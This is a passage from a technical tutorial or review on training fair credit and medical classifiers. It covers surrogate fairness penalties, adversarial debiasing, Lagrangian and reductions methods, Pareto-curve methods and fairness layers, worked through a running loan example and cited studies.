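At w = 5 the measured gap is close to the true 40 points, and the penalty mostly pushes the scores of the applicants at 0.45 and 0.6, where reversing a decision adds the fewest errors. At w = 20 the measured gap is almost exact, but the slope is nearly zero for everyone except the applicants at 0.45. Once those applicants were approved, training would have little slope left to follow.

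If every steepened score is within γ of 0 or 1, each group's average score is within γ of its approval rate, so the measured gap is within 2γ of the true gap. Yao and colleagues prove a bound of this kind and extend it to cases where a few people's scores don't meet this condition. Each exception loosens the bound by an amount that depends on the group sizes, and the bound is tightest when the groups are the same size.

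Padh and colleagues use tanh(c · max(0, t)), which also approaches the yes-or-no decision as c grows, and they report the same trade-off between a close fit and a usable gradient. On an artificial dataset with two features, they compared several surrogates with the true gap across a family of linear classifiers, and theirs followed it most closely. But the function is flat at zero for everyone with a negative t. In the loan example, it does not directly raise the scores of B's refused applicants, so it can narrow the gap only by lowering the scores of A's approved applicants. An older surrogate from Zafar's group, min(0, t), is flat for approved applicants and acts only on refused ones. A developer who wants to avoid levelling down should check which side of the threshold a surrogate acts on.

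### Penalising any trace of the group

Other penalties measure how much a model's output reveals about group membership. Kamishima and colleagues used mutual information for this in 2012. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, give the formula as

R = Σ p(ŷ, g) · log [ p(ŷ, g) / (p(ŷ) · p(g)) ]

where the sum runs over both decisions ŷ and all groups g. If decision and group are independent, p(ŷ, g) equals p(ŷ)·p(g), every logarithm is zero, and so is the penalty. The formula handles three or more groups without any change. To get a gradient, the developer treats each score as the probability of approval, so that a group's approval probability is its mean score.

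That step brings back the blind spot of the mean. For the bank, the penalty is 0.015 with scores and 0.086 with the actual decisions. After A's best applicants fall to 0.517, the version with scores is zero. For two groups and a small gap, it is approximately

π_A π_B D² / (2m(1 − m))

where m is the overall mean score. It therefore behaves much like the squared difference, on a different scale.

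Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell proposed a different approach in 2018. They train a second model, the adversary, to predict the sensitive attribute from the first model's output. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the predictor fixed and adjust the adversary to lower its own loss, L_adv.
2. Hold the adversary fixed and adjust the predictor to lower L − λ · L_adv.

The predictor's loss therefore falls as the adversary's predictions get worse. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label as input, so differences that the label explains do not improve its predictions.

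An adversary can use the whole distribution of scores. From the bank's baseline scores, the best possible adversary correctly predicts the group for 70% of applicants. It predicts A at 0.8 and B at 0.45 and 0.3, and guesses at random at 0.6. After the change to 0.517, its success rate rises to 80%, because everyone at 0.517 is in A and everyone still at 0.8 is in B. The change that eliminated the mean-score penalty therefore increases the adversarial penalty.

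This depends on a good enough adversary. If the adversary is a logistic regression with the score as its only input, its best weight is zero when the groups' mean scores are equal, so it detects no difference between the groups after the change. A stronger adversary avoids this but is harder to train. The predictor also changes at every round, so the adversary may be fitting scores that the predictor no longer produces.

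Distribution-matching penalties compare the two groups' score distributions directly, without a second model. Liu and colleagues use the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence. For score densities p in A and q in B, it is

R = −log [ (∫ p·q)² / (∫ p² · ∫ q²) ]

The numerator measures how much the distributions overlap. If they are identical, the fraction is 1 and the penalty is zero. With real data, the developer estimates each integral from pairs of people. A kernel gives each pair a similarity that is 1 for equal scores and falls towards 0 as the scores move apart. The penalty is then

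log(average similarity within A) + log(average similarity within B) − 2 · log(average similarity between A and B)

With a Gaussian kernel of width 0.1, these averages are 0.47, 0.37 and 0.29 for the bank, and the penalty is 0.74. The next table compares the penalties before and after A's best applicants fall to 0.517.

| Measure | Baseline | After the change to 0.517 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in approval rates | 40 points | 40 points |
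| Squared difference of mean scores | 0.029 | 0 |
| Covariance with the log-odds | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Mutual information, from mean scores | 0.015 | 0 |
| Success rate of the best adversary | 70% | 80% |
| Cauchy-Schwarz divergence, kernel width 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The divergence falls by a fifth, but this result depends on the kernel width. With a very narrow kernel, the penalty would rise from 0.76 to 2.15. Liu and colleagues set the width with a common rule based on the median distance between points, and leave other choices to future work.

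Their theoretical case for the divergence is less convincing than its behaviour in this example. They prove that for two normal distributions it is never larger than the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, and they count this tighter bound as an advantage. But a smaller penalty doesn't imply a fairer model, since the developer can always raise λ. Their argument about scale is stronger. Maximum mean discrepancy, a popular alternative, can be large just because the distributions differ in spread, whereas the divergence corrects for how concentrated each distribution is.

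Matching whole score distributions is also stricter than demographic parity. The bank's most accurate fair rule approves 60% of each group but leaves the two score distributions different. A penalty that forces the distributions together may reduce accuracy without changing approval rates any further. The stricter condition is useful if officials will read the scores directly, or if the threshold may change later.

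### When minimising the surrogate gives the right decisions

In ordinary classification, a loss is Fisher consistent if minimizing it leads to the most accurate decisions when data is unlimited and the model can take any form. Logistic loss passes this test even though it isn't the error rate. In November 2026, Song and colleagues published the corresponding test for a prediction loss combined with a fairness term.

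They consider objectives of the form L(y, t) − λ·F(g, t), averaged over everyone. F is a loss for guessing the group from t, so subtracting it rewards decisions that reveal little about the group. Write L₁ and L₀ for the prediction loss of people who repay and people who default, F_A and F_B for the fairness loss in each group, and c for the threshold that suits the bank's costs. For demographic parity, under mild conditions, the pair is consistent exactly when three things hold for the slopes at t = 0:

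- L₁′(0) < L₀′(0)
- L₁′(0) − L₀′(0) = F_A′(0) − F_B′(0)
- c·L₁′(0) + (1 − c)·L₀′(0) = λ · [π_A·F_A′(0) + π_B·F_B′(0)]

Only the slopes at zero matter, because the decision depends only on the sign of t. For each applicant, the expected objective is a convex curve in t. If the curve slopes downward at zero, its lowest point lies to the right and the model approves; if it slopes upward, the model refuses. The three conditions ensure that, for every applicant, the slope has the sign the optimal rule requires.

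The middle condition, which ordinary classification lacks, requires the two losses to have the same difference in slope at the threshold. If the fairness term is twice as steep as it should be and the other conditions hold, the resulting decisions are optimal for 2λ instead of λ. A developer who chooses λ from the measured trade-off would hardly notice. Violating the last condition can do more harm because it moves the threshold for reasons unrelated to accuracy or the chosen level of fairness.

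Song and colleagues verify four pairs. Hinge loss, which support-vector machines use, is zero once a prediction is correct by a large enough margin. Exponential loss grows very fast as a wrong prediction becomes more confident.

| Prediction loss | Fairness term | Criterion | Group known at prediction | Upper limit on λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Linear in t | Demographic parity | No | Yes |
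| Weighted logistic | Weighted logistic | Demographic parity | Yes | Yes |
| Hinge | Linear in t | Equal opportunity | No | Yes |
| Exponential | Linear in t | Equal opportunity | Yes | None |

The pair in the top row is logistic regression with Zafar's covariance, signed rather than squared. In the loan example, if the model has group membership as an input, the fitted score is η − λ/2 in A and η + λ/2 in B. At λ = 0.3, A's scores become 0.65, 0.45 and 0.15, and B's become 0.95, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.45. The model then approves 60% of each group, as the most accurate fair rule does. The covariance can be misleading in a restricted model or when squared, but it can give the right decisions in this form.

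λ has an upper limit because the linear term can decrease without bound. At λ = 0.4, the formula gives B's best applicants a score of 1, which means infinite log-odds. Above 0.4, each further unit of log-odds for these applicants lowers the fairness term by more than it raises the prediction loss, so the objective has no minimum. The limit depends on the most extreme applicants, and is close to zero if some in A are almost certain to default or some in B are almost certain to repay. Exponential loss avoids the problem because it grows faster than any linear term.

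In practice, training stops just short of the surrogate objective's exact minimum, so a developer also wants to know how far the true objective can be from its own minimum. For the logistic pair, if the surrogate objective is within ε of its minimum, the true objective (weighted errors plus λ times the signed gap) is within √(ε/2) of its minimum. For example, if the surrogate is within 0.02 of its minimum, the true objective is within 0.1 of its minimum. For the symmetric hinge pair, the true objective is always at least as close to its minimum as the surrogate is to its own.

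Song and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with two features and an upper limit of 1.18 on λ. Starting from settings that satisfied the conditions, they changed the error cost, the group cost and λ one at a time, and measured how far the decisions fell short of optimal on 20,000 records. Each curve had its lowest point at the setting the theory gives, and the shortfall rose steeply once λ passed 1.18. A second simulation, with exponential loss and equal opportunity, had the same pattern but no limit on λ. Both models received the true probabilities as inputs, so the simulations test the losses, not how well a model learns from raw features.

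Their application uses 150,000 consumer credit records from a public competition called Give Me Some Credit. The models flag borrowers who will fall at least 90 days behind within two years, and the groups are people under 25 and everyone else. A support-vector machine that weighted a missed delinquency four times as heavily as a false alarm had a true-positive gap of 12.7 percentage points. At λ = 0.9 the gap was 0.15 points, and the weighted error was essentially unchanged (0.0399, against 0.0401 without the penalty). With logistic regression, the gap was 0.5 points at about λ = 0.4, again with little change in weighted error. Too large a weight on the penalty widened the support-vector machine's gap, which was 48.9 points at λ = 2. Unlike a squared penalty, a signed one keeps pushing the gap in the same direction after it reaches zero.

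The gap in this result depends on roughly 217 people who were both under 25 and delinquent, so sampling error alone is around 3 points, far more than the reported 0.15. The "positive" label here is also the bad outcome, so equal opportunity means identifying the same share of future delinquents in each age group. The penalty works by raising the risk scores of people who resemble under-25s, so young borrowers who would have repaid may be refused.

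### Small groups in small batches

Developers usually train large models on mini-batches, updating the weights after every 64 records or so. The average prediction loss in a random batch is right on average. A squared gap isn't. If a batch contains k_A people from A and k_B from B, the expected value of the squared difference in mean scores is

D² + v_A/k_A + v_B/k_B

where v_A and v_B are the variances of the scores within each group. The batch means contain random errors, and squaring turns errors in either direction into a positive amount.

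The extra terms are small when both groups are well represented, but often one is not. In the Bank Marketing data that Yao and colleagues use, the smaller age group has 1,978 of 41,188 clients, or about 3 in a batch of 64. If B were equally rare among the bank's applicants, a batch would have about 61 people from A and 3 from B. With variances of 0.038 and 0.036, the extra terms would add 0.013 to a true squared gap of 0.029, an overestimate of 44%. If training had already reduced the gap to 2 points, the true squared gap would be 0.0004 and the average batch estimate would be 0.013, about 33 times the true value.

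Steep surrogates make this worse, because values near 0 and 1 have a larger variance. Yao and colleagues prove that the variance of the measured approval gap is at most ¼(1/k_A + 1/k_B). With 61 people in one group and 3 in the other, this bound is 0.087. A model with no true gap could therefore have an average squared measured gap about as large as the square of a 30-point gap.

The error affects the trained model as well as the reported number, because training also minimises v_B/k_B. It can do this by moving B's scores closer together, which makes them less informative about who in B will repay and doesn't reduce the approval gap. With a steep surrogate, the variance is smallest when the model approves everyone in the group or no one.

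Developers have several remedies:

- **Draw batches by group.** With 32 people from each group, the extra terms fall to 0.002, or 8% of the bank's squared gap. The developer then has to reweight the prediction loss, so that the batch still represents the population.
- **Subtract the bias.** The batch's own variances give an estimate of the extra terms. This needs at least two people per group, and the corrected penalty can be negative in some batches.
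- **Use two independent batches.** Multiplying the gap in one by the gap in the other gives D² on average, because their errors are unrelated.
- **Keep running averages of the group means.** The developer uses them for the factor 2D in the gradient, and the current batch for the rest. The averages lag slightly behind the model.
- **Calculate the penalty on all the data.** For logistic regression on a table of loan records, this is usually affordable.

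None of these helps much if most batches contain nobody from the relevant group. In the Give Me Some Credit data, 1.4% of borrowers are under 25, so about 41% of random batches of 64 contain none of them. For equal opportunity, the batch needs a borrower who is both under 25 and delinquent, and 91% of batches have none. Drawing each batch by group, or by group and label, is then almost essential. Balancing the whole training set is a cruder alternative. Yao and colleagues tried discarding records from the larger group and duplicating records from the smaller one. Both methods made the models fairer, though accuracy sometimes fell.

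The bias affects some penalties more than others. A signed linear term, such as the one in Song and colleagues' objective, has no bias if the developer calculates the group shares from the full data, because errors in opposite directions cancel. An adversary's loss also avoids the bias because it is an average over individuals. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty is biased. Liu and colleagues calculate it on mini-batches, partly to save time, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the batch size. Their formula includes each person's similarity to themselves, which is always 1. With three people from B, three of the nine pairs are self-pairs. In the loan example, that alone raises the penalty by about 0.45, compared with a true value of 0.74. Leaving out the self-pairs removes most of this error.

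## Setting the penalty weight, or training to a fixed limit instead

Once a developer has written the penalty, λ still needs a value. The usual way to find one is trial and error:

1. Set aside validation records that play no part in training.
2. Train one model for each of perhaps 10 or 20 weights, including λ = 0. The weights should span several orders of magnitude. With the squared penalty in the loan example, halving the approval gap took a weight of 0.57, and closing it took 51.
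3. Measure each model's accuracy and disparity on the validation records, using its actual decisions and not the surrogate.
4. Plot accuracy against disparity, discard any model that another one beats on both, and choose from the rest.

The remaining points estimate the trade-off curve for that kind of model. Because the developer picks a model for its validation results, those results tend to overstate how well it performs, so the final figures should come from a third set of records.

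### Why a weight does not set a level

Suppose the bank wants the gap in approval rates to be at most 10 percentage points. For simplicity, assume it uses no surrogates and directly minimises the error rate of its decisions plus λ times the absolute gap.

| Rule | Error rate | Gap | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.295 | 0.40 | 0.295 + 0.40λ |
| Also approve B at 0.45 | 0.305 | 0.20 | 0.305 + 0.20λ |
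| Also refuse A at 0.6 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |

The baseline has the lowest objective when λ is below 0.05. Between 0.05 and 0.10, the second rule has the lowest objective, and it leaves a 20-point gap. Every λ above 0.10 closes the gap completely.

The bank could get a 10-point gap by approving B's applicants at 0.45 and refusing each of A's applicants at 0.6 with a probability of one half, for an accuracy of 68.5%. The objective for this rule is 0.315 + 0.10λ. At λ = 0.10 it ties with the 20-point rule and the zero-gap rule, and at any other weight one of those two has a lower objective. So no weight makes the rule the bank wants the single best one, however fine the grid.

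The penalty weight λ is the increase in loss that offsets a one-unit reduction in the fairness gap. Along a straight stretch of the trade-off curve, each unit of gap removed adds the same loss, so no weight can single out one point there. Where the curve bends smoothly, each weight leads to a single point, but the developer learns which one only after training.

### Scoring the candidates automatically

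Choosing penalty weights gets harder when each group has its own. In *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026) predicted which patients would progress to end-stage kidney disease, which requires dialysis or a transplant. They used primary-care records for 67,901 high-risk US patients, of whom 2,817 progressed in 2019. They wanted the true-positive rates for Black, Asian and Hispanic non-white patients to match the rate for white patients, so they gave each of the three groups a separate penalty. Trying ten weights for each group would have meant testing 1,000 combinations.

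They used a random search instead. It draws sets of three weights at random on a log scale and trains a logistic regression for each set. Five-fold cross-validation then scores every set: the model trains on four fifths of the data, the remaining fifth supplies the score, and the parts rotate. The search keeps the set with the lowest value of

α · (U / U₀) + (1 − α) · (a₀ − a) / (a₀ − 0.5)

Here U is the combined shortfall in the three groups' true-positive rates, a is accuracy, and U₀ and a₀ are the same quantities for the unpenalised model. The user chooses α, between 0 and 1, to set how much fairness matters.

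The rescaling makes α hard to interpret. At α = 0.5, removing the whole disparity counts as much as losing all the accuracy between the baseline and 50%. For the bank, that loss would be 20.5 points, so when U is the approval gap, every α above about 0.16 leads to full parity. In the kidney study it would have been 45 points, and when the score averaged the three groups by size, all ten values of α from 0.1 to 0.99 led to the same weights.

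That model's accuracy stayed at 95%, its overall true-positive rate rose from 38% to 39%, and its average shortfall fell from 7 points to 1. But the shortfall for Asian patients, who were 2% of the sample, fell only from 15 points to 10. Scoring by the worst-off group instead cut that shortfall to 2–4 points in some models, but their overall true-positive rates fell to 27–32%. So the method of combining the groups mattered more than α.

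The extra missed patients barely lowered accuracy, because only 4% of the sample progressed. A model that never predicts progression would be right 96% of the time. When an outcome is this rare, a developer should replace accuracy in the score with an error measure that gives missed cases more weight.

### The case for a stated limit

Nakamoto and colleagues prefer penalties to constraints partly because ordinary training software can handle them. They also say the two are mathematically equivalent, in that every penalised problem has a constrained problem with the same solution. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed penalty is often the wrong default in deep learning when a requirement is non-negotiable. One of their three reasons is that a constrained problem may have a solution that no penalty weight produces, so the equivalence holds in only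 one direction.

Their example has one adjustable number, x, between 0 and π/2. Cos x stands for the model's error and sin x for its disparity. As x rises, the error falls from 1 to 0 and the disparity rises from 0 to 1. If the limit on disparity is 0.5, the best choice is the largest x that meets it, π/6, where the error is 0.866.

Training with a fixed penalty weight c minimises cos x + c · sin x, where cos x is the error and sin x is the disparity. The second derivative, −cos x − c · sin x, is negative between x = 0 and x = π/2, so the minimum must be at one of those ends. The objective is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. Every c below 1 therefore gives a disparity of 1, as if there were no penalty, and every c above 1 gives a disparity of 0 and the largest possible error. The Lagrange multiplier, which is the weight corresponding to a disparity limit of 0.5, is 0.577 here. But at that weight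 the limit's solution, x = π/6, maximises the objective at 1.155, compared with 0.577 at x = π/2.

This is a worse failure than the bank's, since the bank's 10-point rule at least tied with others at one weight. It matters less if the developer is willing to choose between models at random. Tossing a coin between the two end models gives an average disparity of 0.5 and an average error of 0.5, far below 0.866. Error rates and approval rates average in this way, so with random choice allowed, the best possible curve never bulges as it does here. The argument applies mainly to developers who need one deterministic model, such as a single neural network.

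Another argument for a fixed limit is that a penalty weight is hard to tune. The weight has no natural unit, its effect is hard to predict, and a value that suits one dataset may fail on another. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate this with a network that had to switch off at least half of its connections. Starting from one weight that was too low and one that was too high, they needed seven full training runs to get within a percentage point of the target.

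Their remaining argument is that a fixed limit improves accountability. Anyone can check whether a model meets a limit of 10 points, and relaxing the limit is a visible decision, whereas lowering a penalty weight looks like routine tuning. In the loan example, lowering λ from 0.11 to 0.09 would reopen a 20-point gap between the groups, but the bank's stated objective would not show that a requirement had changed.

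Ramirez and colleagues concede that a penalty suits a soft preference, where no particular threshold matters. A lender that has to satisfy the 80% rule has a threshold, but one that only wants a smaller disparity may not. They also accept that fixed penalties are convenient and often give acceptable results, but argue that an acceptable trade-off is not the same as meeting a requirement. They answer the objection that constrained training can be unstable by arguing that the penalised problem is just as noisy and non-convex, and that using a penalty only moves the difficulty to choosing the weight. A model that meets a limit in training may fail to meet it on new data, whether it was trained with a constraint or a penalty.

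### Letting training adjust the weight

The Lagrangian method keeps the penalty but changes its weight during training. For a limit ε on the disparity, the objective is

L + λ · (disparity − ε)

The developer usually starts with λ = 0 and repeats two steps:

1. **Update the multiplier.** Measure the disparity and add η · (disparity − ε) to λ, where η is a step size. If the result is negative, set λ to zero.
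2. **Update the model.** Hold λ fixed and take an ordinary gradient step on L + λ · disparity.

While the model violates the limit, λ grows and the penalty gets stronger. When the disparity is below the limit, λ shrinks and training gives more weight to prediction. A fixed penalty is the special case η = 0. The first step needs only the value of the disparity, so the developer can use the real approval gap there and keep the surrogate for the second step, which needs a gradient. Cotter and colleagues proposed this combination in 2019.

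Ramirez and colleagues tested how easy the method is to tune on a classification task with 400 data points. The average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 values from 0 to 100, first as fixed penalty weights and then as step sizes for the multiplier.

| | Runs that reached 70% | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty weight | 0 of 20 | 74% at the closest weight, which overshot to 75% |
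| Lagrangian step size | 15 of 20 | 84% |

The five failures came from the smallest step sizes, which made λ grow too slowly. In the successful runs λ settled at about 1.83, between two of the fixed weights on the grid, 1 and 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer grid might well have included a suitable weight, so the experiment is evidence that the Lagrangian method saves training runs, but it doesn't show that a fixed weight could never work. Each Lagrangian run took about 5% longer than a penalised one on this task, and under 2% longer on the task with switched-off connections. Neither task involved group fairness.

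The method can also fail to settle, as the loan example shows. Suppose the limit is 10 points, η is 0.15, and the bank refits its model completely after each change in λ.

| Round | Gap before | New λ | Gap after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 points | 0.045 | 40 points |
| 2 | 40 points | 0.090 | 20 points |
| 3 | 20 points | 0.105 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.090 | 20 points |
| 5 | 20 points | 0.105 | 0 |

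From round 3 on, the model alternates between a 20-point gap and no gap. A smaller step size would not help, because no weight makes the 10-point rule the unique best choice.

In the cosine example, the plain method either oscillates or gets stuck at one end. Ramirez and colleagues fixed this by damping the multiplier λ with a PI controller, which makes it respond to the current violation as well as the accumulated total. With enough damping, the method found the right answer at all the limits they tested, from 0.1 to 0.8, but the damping strength is one more setting to tune.

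When groups are small, the upward bias of gaps measured in small batches can keep λ rising after the model has met the limit. The remedies for a fixed penalty, such as drawing batches by group, also help here. λ can also keep growing indefinitely because the model cannot meet the limit at all.

Researchers have no standard method for training neural networks under fixed fairness limits. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, reviewed the candidate algorithms and built a public test bed from US census data. They found no algorithm proven to converge in the realistic case, which combines random batches, inequality limits and the non-smooth functions that neural networks produce.

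Their own constraints limit the difference between groups' average prediction losses rather than their approval rates, because losses change continuously as the model is adjusted, while approval rates jump. The bank's average loss is 0.557 in group A and 0.617 in B, a difference of only 0.06, even though the approval rates are 40 points apart. Since the bank's scores are exactly right, B's loss can't go lower without better features, so the only way to narrow the difference in loss is to make the predictions for A worse, which is levelling down.

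### The reductions approach

In the oscillating example, half the rounds leave a 20-point gap and half leave none. A bank that picked one of the two models at random for each applicant would therefore have a 10-point gap and 68.5% accuracy, exactly matching the rule it wanted. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) built a general method on this idea in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. Sharma and colleagues compared this method, called Exp-Grad, with their estimated curve.

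They treat training as a game between two players. A learner chooses a classifier to make the error plus the weighted violations as small as possible. An opponent chooses the weights, one for each fairness limit, to make the same total as large as possible, and has a fixed budget for them. Each round has three steps:

1. The opponent moves more of its budget to the limits that recent classifiers have violated most.
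2. The learner trains the best classifier against the current weights.
3. The algorithm averages all the classifiers and all the weights so far. If neither player could gain more than a small amount ν by departing from these averages, it stops.

The second step needs no surrogate for the approval rate, because the weights turn into costs for individual records. For demographic parity with two equal groups, approving someone in A carries a surcharge δ and approving someone in B earns a discount of the same size. At δ = 0.25, the bank's training records look like this:

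| Record | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing | Better decision | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 0.25 | 1 | approve | 0.75 |
| A, defaulted | 1.25 | 0 | refuse | 1.25 |
| B, repaid | −0.25 | 1 | approve | 1.25 |
| B, defaulted | 0.75 | 0 | refuse | 0.75 |

Each record's training weight is the difference between the two costs. With these weights, the best rule approves people in group A above 0.625 and people in group B above 0.375, which gives 60% approval in both groups. Any learning algorithm that accepts weighted records can do this step, including decision trees. The finished model does not have to take group membership as an input.

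Agarwal and colleagues prove that the result comes close to the lowest error possible under the limits, apart from sampling error, which grows as groups get smaller. By their worst-case formula, guaranteeing that the algorithm adds at most 1 point to the disparity and 2 points to the error could take 2.7 billion rounds, though the check in the third step allows it to stop much earlier. The proof also assumes that the learner finds the best classifier in every round. This holds only approximately for logistic regression, which minimises a smooth loss instead of the weighted number of errors.

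In tests on the Adult and COMPAS data, law students' bar exam results and a Dutch census, the method matched or beat two pre-processing methods and one post-processing method, within statistical uncertainty. It reduced disparities substantially with little effect on accuracy on every dataset except the Dutch census, where error rose the most in relative terms.

The method did badly in the kidney study. With a limit of 0.1 it removed the shortfalls, but it identified only 14% of the patients who would progress, compared with 38% for ordinary regression. With a limit of 0.01 it identified 4%. This may be partly because the method was set to minimise plain error. When 4% of patients progress, that favours a model that flags almost nobody, and such a model treats the groups alike. Agarwal and colleagues' method allows other error measures, so a developer could have given missed patients more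 weight. Nakamoto and colleagues used the software's default settings for most options, so a tuned version might have done better.

A randomised classifier may also be unacceptable because it can give two identical applicants different answers. Agarwal and colleagues offer an alternative that tries a grid of penalty weights and keeps one deterministic classifier. It performed almost as well on new data. But the grid has one dimension for demographic parity with two groups, three with four groups, and six for equalized odds with four groups, which they consider too much computation to search. To meet the bank's 10-point limit, a deterministic rule would have to close the gap entirely, because the available gaps are all multiples of 20 points.

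### Tracing the curve without a grid

A developer who doesn't yet know what limit to set may want to see the whole trade-off curve first. Multi-gradient methods treat prediction loss and disparity as two separate objectives, with no fixed weight between them. At each step, they calculate both gradients and find the shortest vector on the line segment between them. Moving against that vector lowers both objectives if any direction does. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the shortest vector is zero and the search stops, because improving one objective would worsen the other.

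Liu and Vicente (2020), in *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning*, extended this to cover the whole curve in one run. Their algorithm starts with five random models and applies several multi-gradient steps to each. Because the batches are random, repeated attempts from the same model produce different results. The algorithm adds the new models to its list, removes any that another model beats on both objectives, and repeats until the list holds as many as 1,500 models.

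On the Adult data, with sex as the attribute and the squared covariance as the penalty, the resulting curve reached almost no approval gap with a loss of about 1.5% of accuracy. Liu and Vicente compared this with solving Zafar's constrained problem repeatedly at different limits. Between 70% and 80% of the models from the repeated solves were worse than another model on both objectives. Across 40 test problems, the remaining models were slightly closer to the best curve, but the multi-gradient method covered more of that curve and needed less computing time per model. That method has its own settings, such as batch sizes and step sizes, which they chose by grid search.

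The method can also leave a gap in error rates because it limits a surrogate, the covariance, instead of the gap itself. Among defendants in the COMPAS data who did not reoffend, the most accurate model wrongly predicted reoffending for 35% of Black defendants and 17.5% of white defendants. The model with zero covariance still had rates of 28% and 23%.

The method in *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lets the developer aim for one part of the curve by setting a ratio between the fairness loss and the prediction loss. Training first lowers whichever loss is too large for that ratio, then uses multi-gradient steps to lower both while staying close to the ratio. The algorithm averages gradients over time to handle batches that lack some groups. It also ignores gradients for the model's smallest parameters, because those gradients may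 be mostly noise.

Du and colleagues tested six ratios on two language tasks. In one, detecting toxic comments with race as the attribute, an ordinary weighted sum behaved much like the cosine example. At the second-strongest fairness setting, its accuracy was 74.1% and its equalized-odds disparity was 5.1. At the strongest setting, the disparity fell to 0.1, but accuracy dropped to 50.8%, close to random guessing. The new method had 69.8% accuracy and a disparity of 2.6 at the same setting.

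On the other task, predicting occupations from biographies with gender as the attribute, the weighted sum looks better than Du and colleagues' summary suggests. At its strongest fairness setting, it had 90.6% accuracy and a disparity of 7.4. Four of the new method's six models were both less accurate and less fair. The other two had lower disparities, the lowest being 4.3, but their accuracies were 81.0% and 75.8%. Du and colleagues rank the methods by how much of the trade-off space each one covers, using a measure they deliberately set to favour fairness, so this wider range raises the new method's score. The ratio between losses doesn't set a level of disparity either, so a bank that wants a 10-point gap would still have to find the right ratio by trial.

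### Building the limit into the model

*Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar, 2026) describes a final neural network layer that enforces a limit on the difference between groups' average outputs. The layer replaces the raw outputs for a batch of people with the closest set of outputs, by squared distance, that meets the limit. For two groups, it lowers every output in the group with the higher average by one fixed amount and raises every output in the other group by another. If the groups differ in size, the smaller group's outputs change more.

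The layer stays in place during training, and its gradient removes the part of each update that would change the average gap, so the network learns only from the rest. Post-processing differs mainly in applying the same correction to a network trained without it.

The guarantee covers average outputs, not decisions. The bank's mean scores are 0.66 for group A and 0.49 for group B. If the groups are the same size and the limit is zero, the layer subtracts 0.085 from every score in A and adds 0.085 to every score in B. Applicants in A at 0.6 fall to 0.515 and keep their approval, while those in B at 0.45 rise to 0.535 and gain it. The averages now match, but the approval rates are 80% in A and 60% in B. Troxell and colleagues explain that limiting the gap in approval rates would make the layer's optimization problem non-convex and non-differentiable, and so impractical for many uses.

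In Troxell and colleagues' experiments, the layer did much better than fixed penalties, though some of the comparisons put the penalties at a disadvantage. One comparison used 2,102 small-business loan applications and limited the differences between rural and other businesses, and between new and established ones. Small increases in λ often made the penalised model predict default for everyone or for no one, so they compared the layer only with a penalty that had a very large weight of 1,000. At that weight, the model also predicted the same outcome for every applicant.

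A wage-prediction task with 1,200 employees and ten separate limits gives a fuller picture:

| Method | Limits met | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness layer | 10 of 10 | 0.0834 |
| Same correction after training | 10 of 10 | 0.0838 |
| Penalty, λ = 100 | 10 of 10 | 0.0933 |
| Penalty, λ = 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.0938 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 1 of 10 | 0.0924 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.01 | 1 of 10 | 0.0827 |

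Here the layer clearly beat the penalties, but correcting an ordinary model after training did nearly as well as the layer. The layer's advantage over this simpler correction was larger on photographs. It detected smiles in the CelebA collection with 81% to 92% accuracy across five network designs, compared with 81% to 89% for correction after training. The penalised models were right only about half the time.

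That last result is due more to the tight limit than to penalties in general. The groups' average log-odds had to agree to within 0.001, which near the threshold is a difference of about 0.025 percentage points in predicted probability. When Troxell and colleagues loosened the limit tenfold, the penalised model's accuracy rose to 71% with one network design and 65% with another, but stayed near 50% with the other three. Closing a 10-point gap wouldn't require a limit this tight, and these experiments don't show how penalties would compare at ordinary tolerances.

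They also ran 32 artificial regression problems in which the groups' average predictions could differ by at most 0.05. The layer had the lowest error on 22 to 27 of them, depending on the batch sizes. Models trained with penalties often exceeded the limit on test data, even though the developers had chosen the weights on validation data. With large batches, they exceeded it 11 times, and in seven of those the gap was at least about seven times the limit.

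The layer has practical drawbacks. Like separate thresholds, it requires knowing each person's group at prediction time. It also scores people in batches, so one applicant's score depends on who else is in the batch. Small batches reduce accuracy, because forcing the averages to match within a handful of people changes their scores a lot. On the smile task, one network's accuracy fell from 89% with batches of 128 to about 75% with batches of four.

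When predictions arrive a few at a time, Troxell and colleagues replace the strict limit with a multiplier that rises and falls from batch to batch, as in the Lagrangian method. Individual batches may then exceed the limit, but the average violation shrinks towards zero as more batches arrive. Their upper bound on this average is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of batches, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many batches.

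## Bilevel training with separate parameters for accuracy and fairness

With a fairness penalty, every weight in the model responds to the sum of the prediction loss and the penalty. A developer can instead divide the weights into two sets and train one for accuracy and the other for fairness. The usual framework for this is bilevel optimisation, in which an outer problem depends on the solution of an inner one:

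minimise f(a, b\*(a)) over a, where b\*(a) is the b that minimises φ(a, b)

Here *f* is the prediction loss, *φ* is the fairness loss, *a* stands for the accuracy parameters and *b* for the fairness parameters. The idea comes from economics, where one firm (the leader) moves first and another (the follower) responds. The leader chooses *a*, knowing how the follower will respond. The resulting pair of choices is a Stackelberg equilibrium.

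### An example with two numbers

Suppose a bank predicts how much applicants can repay each month, using one figure, a, for everyone in group A and another, b, for everyone in group B. The true averages are 2 and 1, in hundreds of dollars. The losses are

- f = (a − 2)² + (b − 1)²
- φ = (a − b)²

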